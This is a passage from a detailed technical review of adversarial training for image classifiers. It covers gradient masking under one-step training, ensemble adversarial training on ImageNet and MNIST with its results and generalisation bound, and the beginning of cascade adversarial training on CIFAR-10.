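The 19% must be the share of the optimum loss that Step-LL reaches, although the paper's wording, "gets within 19% of the optimum loss", suggests a shortfall. If it were a shortfall, the drop to 7% would mean that training had improved the attack, and the paper reports the opposite. The iterative attack may itself miss the maximum, so the true shares could be even lower. A robust network would have low loss under both attacks, so robustness alone would not explain why the share fell.

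Cosine similarity is 1 when two perturbations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If both attacks moved every pixel value by the full budget, a similarity of 0.13 would mean that they moved 56.5% of the values in the same direction. A similarity of 0.02 would mean 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Training made the gradient 70% longer, so it did not just flatten the loss around each image. Flattening alone would have shortened the gradient and might have left its direction little more than noise. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a related failure, in which defences that minimise the gradient at the training points create sharp curvature close to those points. The 2016 network also has this curvature, but not the smaller gradient.

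Tramèr and colleagues also plotted the loss of the trained Inception v3 around individual images. One axis followed the sign of the network's own gradient, and the other followed a perpendicular direction taken from another Inception network, whose perturbations do fool the trained one. In the plots, the loss curves sharply very close to the image, and the slope there poorly predicts the loss further out.

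This is a case of gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) applies the term to any defence that makes the gradient useless to attackers, for example by making it too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues distinguish masking that a network learns from masking that its designer builds in, which they call obfuscated gradients. Designers can build it in with operations that have no usable derivative, randomness at test time, or computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of nine defences published at ICLR 2018 relied on such techniques. An adversarially trained Inception v3 uses none of them and has the same layers as the undefended network, so nobody could detect the masking by inspecting the design.

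A later replication on CIFAR-10 suggests that the size of the training budget matters. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) followed the gradient outwards from many images and recorded the loss. The loss rose quickly and stayed high in undefended networks, rose only a little in networks without masking, and rose sharply then fell almost at once in masked networks. A network trained on Step-LL with a budget of 16 levels classified 53.5% of FGSM images correctly at that budget, but only 0.5% of PGD images. With training and testing at 8 levels, the figures were 31.5% and 23.5%, not far from the 35.0% and 29.5% of a PGD-trained network. But a smaller budget doesn't always prevent masking, since the network trained in 2016 masked its gradient with budgets that averaged under 6 levels.

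### Perturbations from other networks

The measurements explain how Step-LL could fail, but Tramèr and colleagues needed more effective attacks to show that it did. They used 10,000 random test images and a budget of 16 levels. The table gives top-1 error, and the last two columns are for the second test, described below.

| Target network | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Strongest transferred Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two-step iterative |
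|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Perturbations from the target's own gradient do the most harm to the undefended networks, but transferred perturbations do more harm to the trained ones. The trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images perturbed with its own gradient and 36.3% of those perturbed with Inception v4's. Perturbations from each of the four source networks caused an error rate of at least 35.2%. The white-box attack raised the error 4.6 points above the rate on clean images, while the best transfer attack raised it 14.3 points.

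This reversal means that the white-box attack behind the 26.6% figure was weak. A white-box attacker could also use Inception v4's perturbations, so the best white-box attack must cause an error of at least 36.3%. Tramèr and colleagues advise researchers to test every defence with both white-box and black-box attacks.

Training gave some protection against transferred perturbations. Images transferred from Inception v4 caused 43.8% error on the undefended Inception v3, and training reduced that error by 7.5 points. In the white-box test, training had appeared to reduce error by 43 points. For Inception ResNet v2, the reductions were 7.0 points on transferred images and 29.3 points in the white-box test.

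The trained network also produced weaker attacks. Step-LL perturbations computed on the undefended Inception v3 caused 39.2% error on Inception v4, while those computed on the trained version caused 31.1%. This counts against the milder explanation that the network had merely learned to recognise the perturbations it saw in training, because its perturbations should then have fooled other networks as often as those from the undefended one.

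The 2016 argument for black-box safety relied on two assumptions. These results contradict the first, that the trained network would resist transferred one-step perturbations as well as those computed on the network itself. The second, that iterative perturbations transfer poorly, held up in the attacks Tramèr and colleagues tried.

Athalye and colleagues list four more signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
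- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The 2016 results had already shown the last sign, since Step-LL accuracy was slightly higher at 8 levels than at 2. Checking for such signs is still useful. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that two existing tests, one of them a simple plot of the loss, would have exposed masking in a much newer defence. However, passing such checks is weaker evidence than failing them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that a defence that injects random noise shows none of the five signs, yet attacks that estimate the gradient over the randomness still break it.

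### A random first step

The loss plots suggested a second test. If the misleading curvature lies close to the clean image, an attacker can leave that region before computing the gradient. R+FGSM does this with a random step of size α, smaller than ε:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), where z is random noise from a normal distribution

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

The two steps add up to at most ε, so the image stays within the budget, and the attack still needs only one gradient. R+Step-LL is the same attack aimed at the least likely class. On ImageNet, α was half of ε, so each step was about 8 levels. Apart from clipping to the valid range, each pixel value therefore either moved 16 levels or returned to its original value. If the random signs are unrelated to the gradient, the attack changes only about half of the pixel values that Step-LL could.

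Even so, it was stronger. White-box error rose from 26.6% to 64.8% on the adversarially trained Inception v3, and from 21.4% to 37.5% on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. Error on the undefended networks also rose, but by at most 10.4 points, which suggests that the loss is somewhat uneven near clean images even without adversarial training.

Comparing R+Step-LL with a two-step iterative attack isolates the effect of the first gradient. Both attacks end with a gradient step, but R+Step-LL starts with a random step, while the iterative attack starts with another gradient step. On the trained Inception v3, R+Step-LL caused 64.8% error and the iterative attack caused 58.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradients at clean images are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This does not hold for the trained Inception ResNet v2, where the iterative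 attack caused about four points more error. Even R+Step-LL causes far less error than a longer search can, since the iterative least-likely attack caused 98.5% error in the 2016 tests.

The random step does not help an attacker who relies on transfer. Perturbations computed on Inception v4 caused 36.3% error on the adversarially trained Inception v3 without the random step and 31.4% with it. An attacker who can query the target and read its class scores could run R+FGSM by estimating the gradient at the randomly shifted point. This attack does not apply if the target returns only a label.

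### MNIST and the exception of input dropout

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the tests on MNIST with four small architectures, labelled A to D. They trained each on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3, and used the predicted label in the attack to prevent label leaking. Network B has input dropout, which randomly deletes some pixels during training, so they also trained a copy of it without that layer. The last three columns give the error after adversarial training.

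| Network | One-step share of iterative loss, before and after training | FGSM | R+FGSM | Strongest transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 17%, 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 25%, 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23%, 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C, convolutional with tanh activations | 25%, 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
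| D, fully connected | 49%, 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

As on ImageNet, transferred perturbations and FGSM with a random first step (R+FGSM) both do more harm than white-box FGSM, except in network B with input dropout. On network C, the transferred images do more harm than R+FGSM, so a random step does not always overcome the masking. Network D stays closest to linear, which fits the argument that the degenerate solution requires a flexible network.

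Removing input dropout from B raises its error under R+FGSM from 11.1% to 40.6%. Its error under FGSM falls from 11.6% to 4.3%, so testing with FGSM alone would make the change look like an improvement. According to the paper, input dropout helps because its random deletions make the training perturbations more varied, much as a random first step would. Dropout in the middle layers does not have this effect.

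Input dropout is a limited remedy. It helped networks A, C and D only marginally, and even in network B, the one-step loss after training was only 8% of the loss that the iterative attack found. It also slowed training considerably. Tramèr and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet networks because earlier work had found that it significantly reduces accuracy on that dataset.

### Training on randomised one-step examples

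If a random first step exposes the masking, training on R+FGSM examples might prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by training network A on MNIST for 100 epochs. It reached over 90% accuracy on R+FGSM images but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD kept 93.2% accuracy against 40-step PGD.

The random step changes where the attack computes its gradient, but training still uses only one gradient and lowers the loss at the point it leads to. The weights being trained affect both the gradient and the loss, so training can still reach the degenerate solution. In a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that later work had made similar training succeed by tuning the sizes of the two steps. Their own remedy in 2017 was to take some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients don't depend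 on the weights being trained.

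## Ensemble adversarial training on ImageNet and MNIST

Ensemble adversarial training still uses one-step perturbations, but it computes most of them on networks that are already trained. The network being trained therefore cannot lower its loss by making these perturbations weaker.

In the invented example with a single attack direction, the network's own gradient never pointed to the damaging image at δ = −1, so training never included it. If a pre-trained network's gradient points there, training includes that image, and the network can lower its loss on the image only by classifying it better. Training still excludes damaging images that none of the gradients point to.

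Tramèr and colleagues considered two alternatives. Multi-step attacks approximate the worst case better but require a lot of computation. A second network could learn to generate the perturbations, but they expected this to need careful tuning, because training could reach a similar degenerate solution if either network became too strong for the other.

### The training procedure

The method needs one or more pre-trained networks, which on ImageNet were ordinary undefended ones. Each mini-batch then goes through five steps:

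1. Draw 16 images and their labels from the training set.
2. Choose one source at random, either the network being trained or one of the pre-trained networks.
3. Compute Step-LL perturbations on that source for eight of the images.
4. Replace those eight images with their perturbed versions, keeping the correct labels.
5. Update the weights of the network being trained, and leave the pre-trained networks as they are.

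With two pre-trained networks, half of the training images are clean, a third have perturbations from the pre-trained networks, and a sixth have perturbations from the network being trained. Because the source changes at random, the same image can have different perturbations in different epochs.

In ensemble adversarial training, the "ensemble" is the set of networks that supply perturbations. The result is a single classifier that takes no more computation to run than an undefended one. Other defences keep several classifiers and let them vote. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, describe a variant that picks one classifier at random for each prediction, so that an attacker does not know which one to attack. They class that variant as gradient masking, and ensemble adversarial training as a form of adversarial training.

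### Networks and cost

Tramèr's team trained three ImageNet networks this way:

| Network trained | Pre-trained sources |
|---|---|
| Inception v3, two sources | Inception v3, ResNet v2 with 50 layers |
| Inception v3, three sources | Inception v3, ResNet v2 with 50 layers, Inception ResNet v2 |
| Inception ResNet v2, two sources | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 |

The test perturbations came from three holdout models that had supplied none of the training perturbations: Inception v4, ResNet v1 with 50 layers, and ResNet v2 with 101 layers. All three are closely related to the pre-trained source models. ResNet v2 with 101 layers, for instance, is a deeper version of a network that supplied training perturbations to both Inception v3 models. The test therefore shows whether robustness extends to perturbations from similar networks, and is weaker evidence about perturbations from very different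 ones.

Each update can take less computation than in ordinary one-step training. A pre-trained network's gradient at a given image never changes, so it can be computed once and stored. With two pre-trained networks, only one mini-batch in three on average then needs a new gradient to make its adversarial examples. One-step training adds about 50% to the computation of an ordinary update, and stored gradients would cut this to about 17%, or 12.5% with three pre-trained networks. Step-LL needs only the sign of each gradient entry. At one bit per pixel value, the signs for all 1.28 million training images would take about 43 gigabytes for each pre-trained network. If training cropped or flipped the images at random, each version would need its own gradient.

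Tramèr's team kept all the networks in memory instead of storing the gradients, and halved the mini-batch on each of their 50 machines from 32 images to 16 to make room. Training converged more slowly, which they attribute to the smaller mini-batches and to harder adversarial examples. The two Inception v3 networks needed 450,000 updates, or 280 passes through the training set, compared with 150,000 updates and 187 passes for the network of Kurakin and colleagues, so they processed about 50% more images. Inception ResNet v2 took 175 passes, slightly more than the roughly 160 a baseline network needed.

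### A bound on the error under a new attack

Training on perturbations from a few fixed networks is useful only if it also makes the model robust to attacks from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues treat this as domain adaptation, in which a model is trained on data from one or more distributions and tested on data from another.

Let A₁, …, Aₖ be the distributions of perturbed images that k fixed attacks produce, and let A* be the distribution that a future attacker produces. The network trains on N images, N/k from each of the k attacks. For any network h in the class H of possible networks, let R̂(h) be its average loss on these training images and R*(h) its expected loss on images from A*. With probability at least 1 − η, every h in H then satisfies

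|R̂(h) − R*(h)| ≤ disc + 2R_N(H) + O(√(ln(1/η)/N))

The left side is the gap between the training loss and the loss under the new attack. If the gap and the training loss are both small, the network resists the new attack. The result follows from a theorem by Zhang, Zhang and Ye (2013), in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. Each term on the right covers a different reason why the two losses might differ:

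- **Sampling error.** The last term covers the chance of an unrepresentative training sample. If the loss is the error rate and each attack supplies an equal share of the images, the formula of Zhang and colleagues reduces this term to √(ln(1/η)/2N). For 1.28 million images and η = 1%, it is about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.
- **Complexity.** R_N(H) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks in H can fit noise, as Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) explain in *Domain Adaptation*. To compute it, one attaches a random +1 or −1 to each training image, finds the network whose losses follow these signs most closely, and averages the strength of the match over many random draws. For a fixed class of limited complexity, it approaches zero as N grows.
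- **Discrepancy.** The first term, disc, measures how different the new attack is from the training attacks.

The discrepancy is

disc = (1/k) Σᵢ max | P(h₁ and h₂ agree on Aᵢ) − P(h₁ and h₂ agree on A*) |

where the maximum covers all pairs of networks h₁ and h₂ in H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two networks give the same answer on 95% of the images from every training attack but on only 40% of the images from a new attack. The discrepancy is then at least 0.55. A network with 5% error on the training attacks could have 60% error on the new one without violating the bound.

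Zhang and colleagues bound the difference between two domains by the discrepancy plus a term for how much the correct labels differ on the same inputs. The bound for ensemble training omits this term, which is reasonable for small perturbations because they do not change what the image shows.

The bound guarantees robustness to future attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than the training attacks. It does not specify which attacks those are, and the discrepancy can be large for an attack of an unfamiliar kind. An MNIST experiment in the same paper illustrates the risk, although it did not involve ensemble training. Tramèr and colleagues rotated digits by 20 degrees before running I-FGSM against the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The network classified more than 95% of the digits correctly after rotation alone, but its accuracy fell to 65% when I-FGSM was added. Flipping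 five random pixels as well brought its accuracy below 50%.

The bound is also of little use for deep networks. If H is flexible enough to fit any pattern of errors on the N training images, the complexity term reaches 1, which is the most that two error rates can differ. A flexible class may also contain two networks that agree on every training attack but disagree on a mild new one, which makes the discrepancy large.

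The bound does not cover white-box attacks, because it holds only for an A* fixed in advance, and a white-box attacker computes new perturbations for the trained network. Tramèr's team considered stronger guarantees out of reach for tasks as large as ImageNet and relied on experiments.

### Results against transfer attacks on ImageNet

Tramèr's team used five attacks with a budget of 16 levels: Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD. They computed each attack on the three holdout models separately and on all three together, which makes 20 transfer attacks. The worst-case column gives the highest error any single attack caused on 10,000 test images, not the error from picking the worst attack for each image. All figures are top-1 error.

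| Network and training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst of 20 transfer attacks | Worst case minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 29.2 |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 18.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble, two sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 10.4 |
| Inception v3, ensemble, three sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 9.2 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% | 24.8 |
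| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% | 14.7 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble, two sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 6.8 |

Ensemble training gives both architectures their lowest worst-case error. With two pre-trained source models, it reduces this error by 6.8 points for Inception v3 and 7.5 points for Inception ResNet v2 compared with one-step training. The gap between worst-case and clean error falls by about half. One-step training alone reduces the worst-case error of an undefended network by about ten points for each architecture, which is more than half of the total improvement.

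Compared with one-step training, ensemble adversarial training raises error on clean images by 1.6 points for Inception v3 with two sources, 2.2 points for Inception v3 with three, and only 0.4 points for Inception ResNet v2. Under the worst attack, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 has 7.4 points lower top-1 accuracy and 3.1 points lower top-5 accuracy than the undefended model has on clean images.

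FGSM transferred best, while R+Step-LL and the iterative attacks were less effective. Computing perturbations on all three holdout models together was no more effective than using the models separately. Smaller perturbation budgets gave similar results.

An attacker who knows about the defence could also train a similar defended network and use it as the source. The 20 attacks do not cover this case because the holdout models were all undefended. Defended sources can be effective, since perturbations from the one-step trained Inception ResNet v2 had caused 35.9% error on the one-step trained Inception v3, almost as much as the 36.3% from Inception v4. Tramèr's team therefore tested the Inception v3 trained with two sources on perturbations from the one trained with three, and report that it was not vulnerable to them.

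The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 won the first round of the 2017 NIPS defence competition, but Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge in a revised abstract that more elaborate transfer attacks later reduced their models' accuracy.

### Decoupling and diversity

Taking perturbations from pre-trained networks decouples them from the weights being trained and makes them more diverse. Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to decoupling, based on the two Inception v3 networks. Adding a third pre-trained source increases diversity, but it lowered the worst-case transfer error by only 0.6 points, which is within sampling error for 10,000 images. It also raised the error under white-box Step-LL from 30.0% to 43.3%.

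The comparison does not fully separate the effects of decoupling and diversity. Moving from one-step training to two pre-trained sources introduces decoupling and two new kinds of perturbation at once, so diversity could also have contributed to that larger gain. Adding the third source changes decoupling as well as diversity, because it raises the share of perturbations that come from fixed networks from two thirds to three quarters. Using a single pre-trained network would be a cleaner test, but Tramèr's team tried that only on MNIST.

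They attribute the rise to 43.3% to the smaller share of the network's own perturbations in training, a quarter instead of a third. The attack itself may also have become more effective. On Inception v3, one-step training had reduced Step-LL's loss from 19% to 7% of the iterative attack's loss. After ensemble training, it was 13% with two sources and 18% with three, close to the undefended level. On Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training raised it from 8% to 14%. The 43.3% may therefore partly reflect a less misleading gradient, so it does not by itself show that the network became less robust.

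After ensemble training, a two-step iterative attack did more damage than R+Step-LL. This is further evidence of a more useful gradient, since the gradient at the clean image was again a better guide than a random direction.

Some masking probably remained in the Inception v3 trained with two sources. The worst transfer attack on it caused 34.0% error, while Step-LL computed on the model's own gradient caused only 30.0%. This is not conclusive, because the worst transfer attack was probably FGSM, which may be stronger than Step-LL.

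### White-box attacks still succeed

Ensemble training did not protect against white-box R+Step-LL or iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues leave out the error rates because they resemble those of the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks, which were 64.8% for R+Step-LL and 98.5% for the iterative least-likely attack.

This contradicts Xu and colleagues, who write that transferred one-step examples approximate the most damaging image in the box well, and that training on them approximately minimises the worst-case loss. If the training did that, iterative white-box attacks would cause little error. The transferred examples approximate the damage that other networks' perturbations can do, which is a much weaker standard. Tramèr's team were less concerned about R+Step-LL and iterative attacks because those attacks transferred poorly.

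### Counting adversarial directions

A network can have adversarial examples near almost every image and still resist most transferred perturbations, if those examples lie in a narrow range of directions that other networks' gradients rarely point in. To estimate how wide this range is, Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of the same size each fool the network on a given image.

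The search relies on the network's gradient. FGSM changes every pixel value in the direction of the gradient's sign, but perpendicular perturbations cannot all match that sign pattern closely. Suppose that k mutually perpendicular perturbations each change every pixel value by the full budget, and that each achieves at least a fraction α of a perfect match with the sign pattern. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these fractions add up to at most 1, so kα² ≤ 1 and α is at most 1/√k.

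A regular Hadamard matrix reaches this limit. It is a square table of +1s and −1s with k perpendicular rows, each of which adds up to √k. For k = 4, the rows can be

(+1, +1, +1, −1), (+1, +1, −1, +1), (+1, −1, +1, +1), (−1, +1, +1, +1)

Tramèr's team repeat each row until it covers the image, then multiply it by the signs of the gradient, so that +1 means moving with the gradient and −1 means moving against it. They also shuffle the pixel positions at random, because some gradient entries are much larger than others.

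| Perpendicular perturbations, k | Pixel values moved with the gradient | Expected rise in a linear loss, relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 16 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 55% | 10% |

Each such perturbation follows the gradient on only 55% of the pixel values, so if nearly all of 100 such perturbations fool the network, the image is very fragile.

The team ran the search on 500 images that the networks classified correctly, with budgets of 4, 10 and 16 levels and at most 100 directions per image. On the undefended Inception v3, they found over 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the images. On the one-step trained version, at budgets of 10 levels or more, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the rest. After ensemble training with two sources, few images had many adversarial directions.

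A count of zero does not prove that an image is safe, because the search tries only perturbations that align with the network's gradient. If the gradient is misleading, the search can miss perturbations that would succeed. Tramèr's team give this explanation for the 80% of images without adversarial directions after one-step training. The same caution applies to the ensemble-trained network, whose gradient was still less reliable than an undefended network's. Iterative attacks defeat it on most images, so many images with few or no counted directions must still have adversarial examples nearby. High counts are more informative, since each counted direction is a perturbation that succeeded, and many of them together indicate a wide adversarial region. Ensemble training made such regions rare, which is consistent with its better results against transfer attacks.

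### Results on MNIST

On MNIST, Tramèr's team trained two more versions of each of the architectures A to D. One version took training perturbations from a single pre-trained network of its own architecture, and the other took them from three pre-trained networks, with architectures A, C and D or B, C and D. All networks trained for 12 epochs on FGSM examples. The tests ran FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD on source networks of all four architectures, giving 12 transfer attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.3. (The caption of the results table gives 16, apparently a slip from the ImageNet experiments.) The source networks were newly trained copies with different random starting weights, so none had supplied training perturbations.

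| Architecture | Pre-trained sources | White-box FGSM | Worst transfer attack | Average transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | none | 2.2% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| | one | 7.0% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| | three | 5.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | none | 11.6% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| | one | 10.5% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| | three | 14.0% | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| C, convolutional with tanh activations | none | 3.7% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
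| | one | 1.9% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| | three | 3.6% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| D, fully connected | none | 25.5% | 32.5% | 23.5% |
| | one | 21.5% | 38.6% | 28.0% |
| | three | 29.4% | 29.8% | 15.6% |

The rows marked "none" show ordinary one-step training, which already removed much of the error caused by transferred attacks. The strongest transferred FGSM attack caused between 59% and 86% error on the undefended networks. Clean error stayed low, and ensemble training raised it by at most 0.4 points.

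The results on architectures A and C support the claim about decoupling. A single pre-trained network adds little variety, yet it cut the worst-case error from 10.8% to 6.6% on A and from 29.3% to 17.2% on C. Adding two more reduced the error by a further 0.1 points on A and 2.7 points on C. Architecture B gained little, as expected, because input dropout had already prevented most of the masking.

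Architecture D goes against the claim. Compared with one-step training, using one pre-trained network raised its worst-case error from 32.5% to 38.6% and its average error from 23.5% to 28.0%. With three, the average fell to 15.6%, so diversity seems to have mattered more than decoupling here. D is the network closest to linear and had the least masking of A, C and D, so decoupling had less to correct, and a second network of type D may have added little that was new. The paper does not explain the result, and part of the rise could be due to chance because only one network was trained for each setting.

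Ensemble training did not reliably remove gradient masking either. When trained with one pre-trained network, model C misclassified only 1.9% of white-box FGSM images but 17.2% of images from the worst transfer attack. Half of its training perturbations still came from its own gradient, and it evidently learned to weaken those perturbations.

The tests provide only limited evidence about attacks from unfamiliar source models. For the versions trained with three pre-trained networks, three of the four architectures used to generate test attacks had also been used to generate training perturbations. Tramèr's team report that robustness to attacks from the fourth architecture also increased.

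### An outside test with generated perturbations

All these transfer attacks use the gradient of a substitute network directly. An attacker can instead train a network to produce the perturbations. Tramèr's team did not test this, but they report that *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) did. It found ensemble adversarial training resilient to such perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they say, and often more robust than training on iterative attacks.

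The attack, AdvGAN, trains a generator that takes an image and returns a perturbation. The generator's loss has three parts. The first rewards perturbations that make the target network misclassify the image as a particular class. The second rewards perturbed images that another network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. The third penalises large perturbations. Once trained, the generator needs no further access to the target.

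Xiao and colleagues trained generators on undefended networks, then tested the perturbed images on defended networks of the same architecture. They limited perturbations to 0.3 on MNIST and 8 pixel levels on CIFAR-10. They trained each ensemble-defended network using FGSM examples and two pre-trained networks of other architectures. The table shows the attack's success rate, so lower is better for the defence. MNIST networks A and B use architectures from Tramèr's experiments, but C is different from the network labelled C above.

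| Network attacked | One-step training | Ensemble training | Iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, B | 7.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, C | 18.7% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 16.0% | 14.3% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.3% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

The results support the claim as Tramèr's team worded it. Ensemble training beats one-step training on all five networks, by 0.3 to 5.2 points, and beats iterative training on three of them. The differences from iterative training on MNIST are all below one point. In another test, the attacker could not access the undefended network's weights and trained a local copy from its outputs. These attacks again succeeded least often against networks with ensemble training, at rates of 10.3% on MNIST and 12.5% on CIFAR-10.

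The large gaps on CIFAR-10 need careful interpretation because Xiao's team do not report the defended networks' clean error. Training on iterative examples tends to raise clean error, and if the success rate includes images that the network would have misclassified anyway, the attack caused only part of the 29.5%. FGSM images computed on the undefended ResNet show the same pattern, with 22.8% success against iterative training and 10.0% against ensemble training. The test included networks trained on iterative examples, which Wiyatno and colleagues overlook when they object that its defences had trained only on FGSM examples.

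A more serious limit is that the attacker does not know about the defence and trains the generator against the original network. Xiao and colleagues chose this weak threat model deliberately. The test therefore measures transfer from an undefended network, the kind of attack that ensemble training prepares for. An attacker with access to the defended network could train the generator on it directly. Xiao's team did this with the public PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues and reduced its accuracy to 88.9%, compared with 93.7% under their PGD attack. They report no such test on an ensemble-trained network, but the success of other white-box attacks suggests that such a network would have done much worse.

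## Cascade adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Ensemble adversarial training computed its extra perturbations on undefended networks, using a single gradient step for each. The resulting networks still failed against iterative white-box attacks. Cascade adversarial training instead computes its extra perturbations iteratively, on a network that has already had adversarial training. Taesik Na, Jong Hwan Ko and Saibal Mukhopadhyay of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented the method at ICLR 2018 in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*.

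### Iterative perturbations between defended networks

Na and colleagues began with four 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks, two undefended and two trained on their own Step-LL examples, as in the 2016 ImageNet experiment. One network of each kind served as a source of perturbations and the other as a target. The sources and targets started from different weights. The table gives each target's accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16 levels.

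| Target | FGSM, undefended source | FGSM, defended source | I-FGSM, undefended source | I-FGSM, defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| One-step trained | 66.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.5% |

FGSM perturbations from the defended source do less damage to both targets than those from the undefended source. This fits the earlier finding that one-step training makes a network's own gradient less useful for guiding attacks. Iterative perturbations instead mainly harm targets of the same kind as their source, defended or undefended. I-FGSM on the defended source cuts the defended target's accuracy to 28.5%, while I-FGSM on the undefended source cuts it only to 55.8%. When Na and colleagues swapped the sources and targets, the two figures were 25.3% and 61.2%.

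These results weaken the 2016 argument for black-box safety, which assumed that iterative perturbations transfer poorly. Between undefended CIFAR-10 networks, iterative perturbations transfer better than one-step ones, reducing accuracy to 2.7%, compared with 16.2% for FGSM. The 2016 tests included no defended networks, so they could not have shown that defended networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from one another.

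Na and colleagues infer that the training method shapes the loss surface, so networks trained the same way have similar weaknesses. As evidence, they report that iterative perturbations from two defended networks correlate more strongly than those from a defended and an undefended network. The correlations are small, with plotted averages between about 0.04 and 0.09. If both perturbations moved every pixel value by the full budget, a correlation of 0.09 would mean they moved 54.5% of the values in the same direction. But the networks take 24 × 24 crops with 1,728 pixel values, and chance typically produces correlations of only about ±0.02 over that many values. Slight agreement across so many values can still raise the loss considerably.

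### Training the second network

The cascade uses these shared weaknesses as training material:

1. Train a source network on its own Step-LL examples, with an additional loss that the next part explains.
2. Run I-FGSM on this source, using the CIFAR-10 training images and every budget from 1 to 16 levels, and keep the results.
3. Go back to the weights from which the source network started, and train a second network from there.
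4. For the adversarial half of each mini-batch, mix the stored iterative images at random with Step-LL examples computed on the second network as it currently stands.

The iterative attack runs only on the first network, so its perturbations stay fixed while the second network trains. As in ensemble training, the network being trained cannot weaken these perturbations by distorting its own gradient. Only the Step-LL examples depend on its current weights.

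Keeping the images fixed also saves computation. At about 1.25ε steps each, the 16 budgets take about 170 steps per image, or 8.5 million gradient computations for the 50,000 training images. Training the second network takes 94,000 updates of 128 images each, or about 12 million gradient computations. Making the images adds about 70% of the computation of an ordinary training run, and several networks can share them. Running I-FGSM anew on half of each mini-batch would take roughly 44 million gradient computations if the budgets followed the 2016 distribution, which averages 5.8 levels. However, the cascade first requires a complete training run for the source network.

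The drawback is that the stored images target the source network's weaknesses, so they are the worst case for the second network only to the extent that it shares them.

Iterative adversarial images transfer much less between deeper networks defended by one-step adversarial training. When Na and colleagues repeated the transfer test with 110-layer networks, iterative images from one defended network left another with 73.2% accuracy, compared with 28.5% for 20-layer networks. Images from an undefended network lowered accuracy slightly more, to 70.5%. The observation that inspired cascade adversarial training therefore no longer held for one-step trained networks of the depth used in its main experiments. They suggest that larger networks have more freedom, so separate training runs end in states that differ more.

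The second network starts from the same weights as the source, which already include ten epochs of preliminary training, because a shared start can make adversarial images transfer more effectively. In tests with 20-layer networks, iterative adversarial images from a network trained with the additional loss reduced the accuracy of a one-step adversarially trained network to 18.2% when the two had started from the same weights, and to 30.4% when they had not. An attacker normally doesn't know a target's starting weights, so mainly the defender can use this advantage.

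### Pulling the embeddings together

The additional loss acts on the embedding, which in this paper is the vector of numbers that the network feeds into the softmax function. Athalye and colleagues describe the same numbers as logits, or class scores. If E is the embedding of a clean image and E_adv that of its adversarial version, the total loss is

Loss = weighted mini-batch loss + λ₂ · Σ ‖E_adv − E‖²

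The first term is the loss used in the 2016 experiment, with the same weight of 0.3 on adversarial images. The second is the sum of the squared distances between the embeddings of the clean and adversarial versions of each image. It requires both versions to be in the same mini-batch, whereas in 2016 the adversarial image replaced the clean one. A mini-batch of 128 with 64 adversarial images therefore contains 64 different photographs, each in a clean and an adversarial version.

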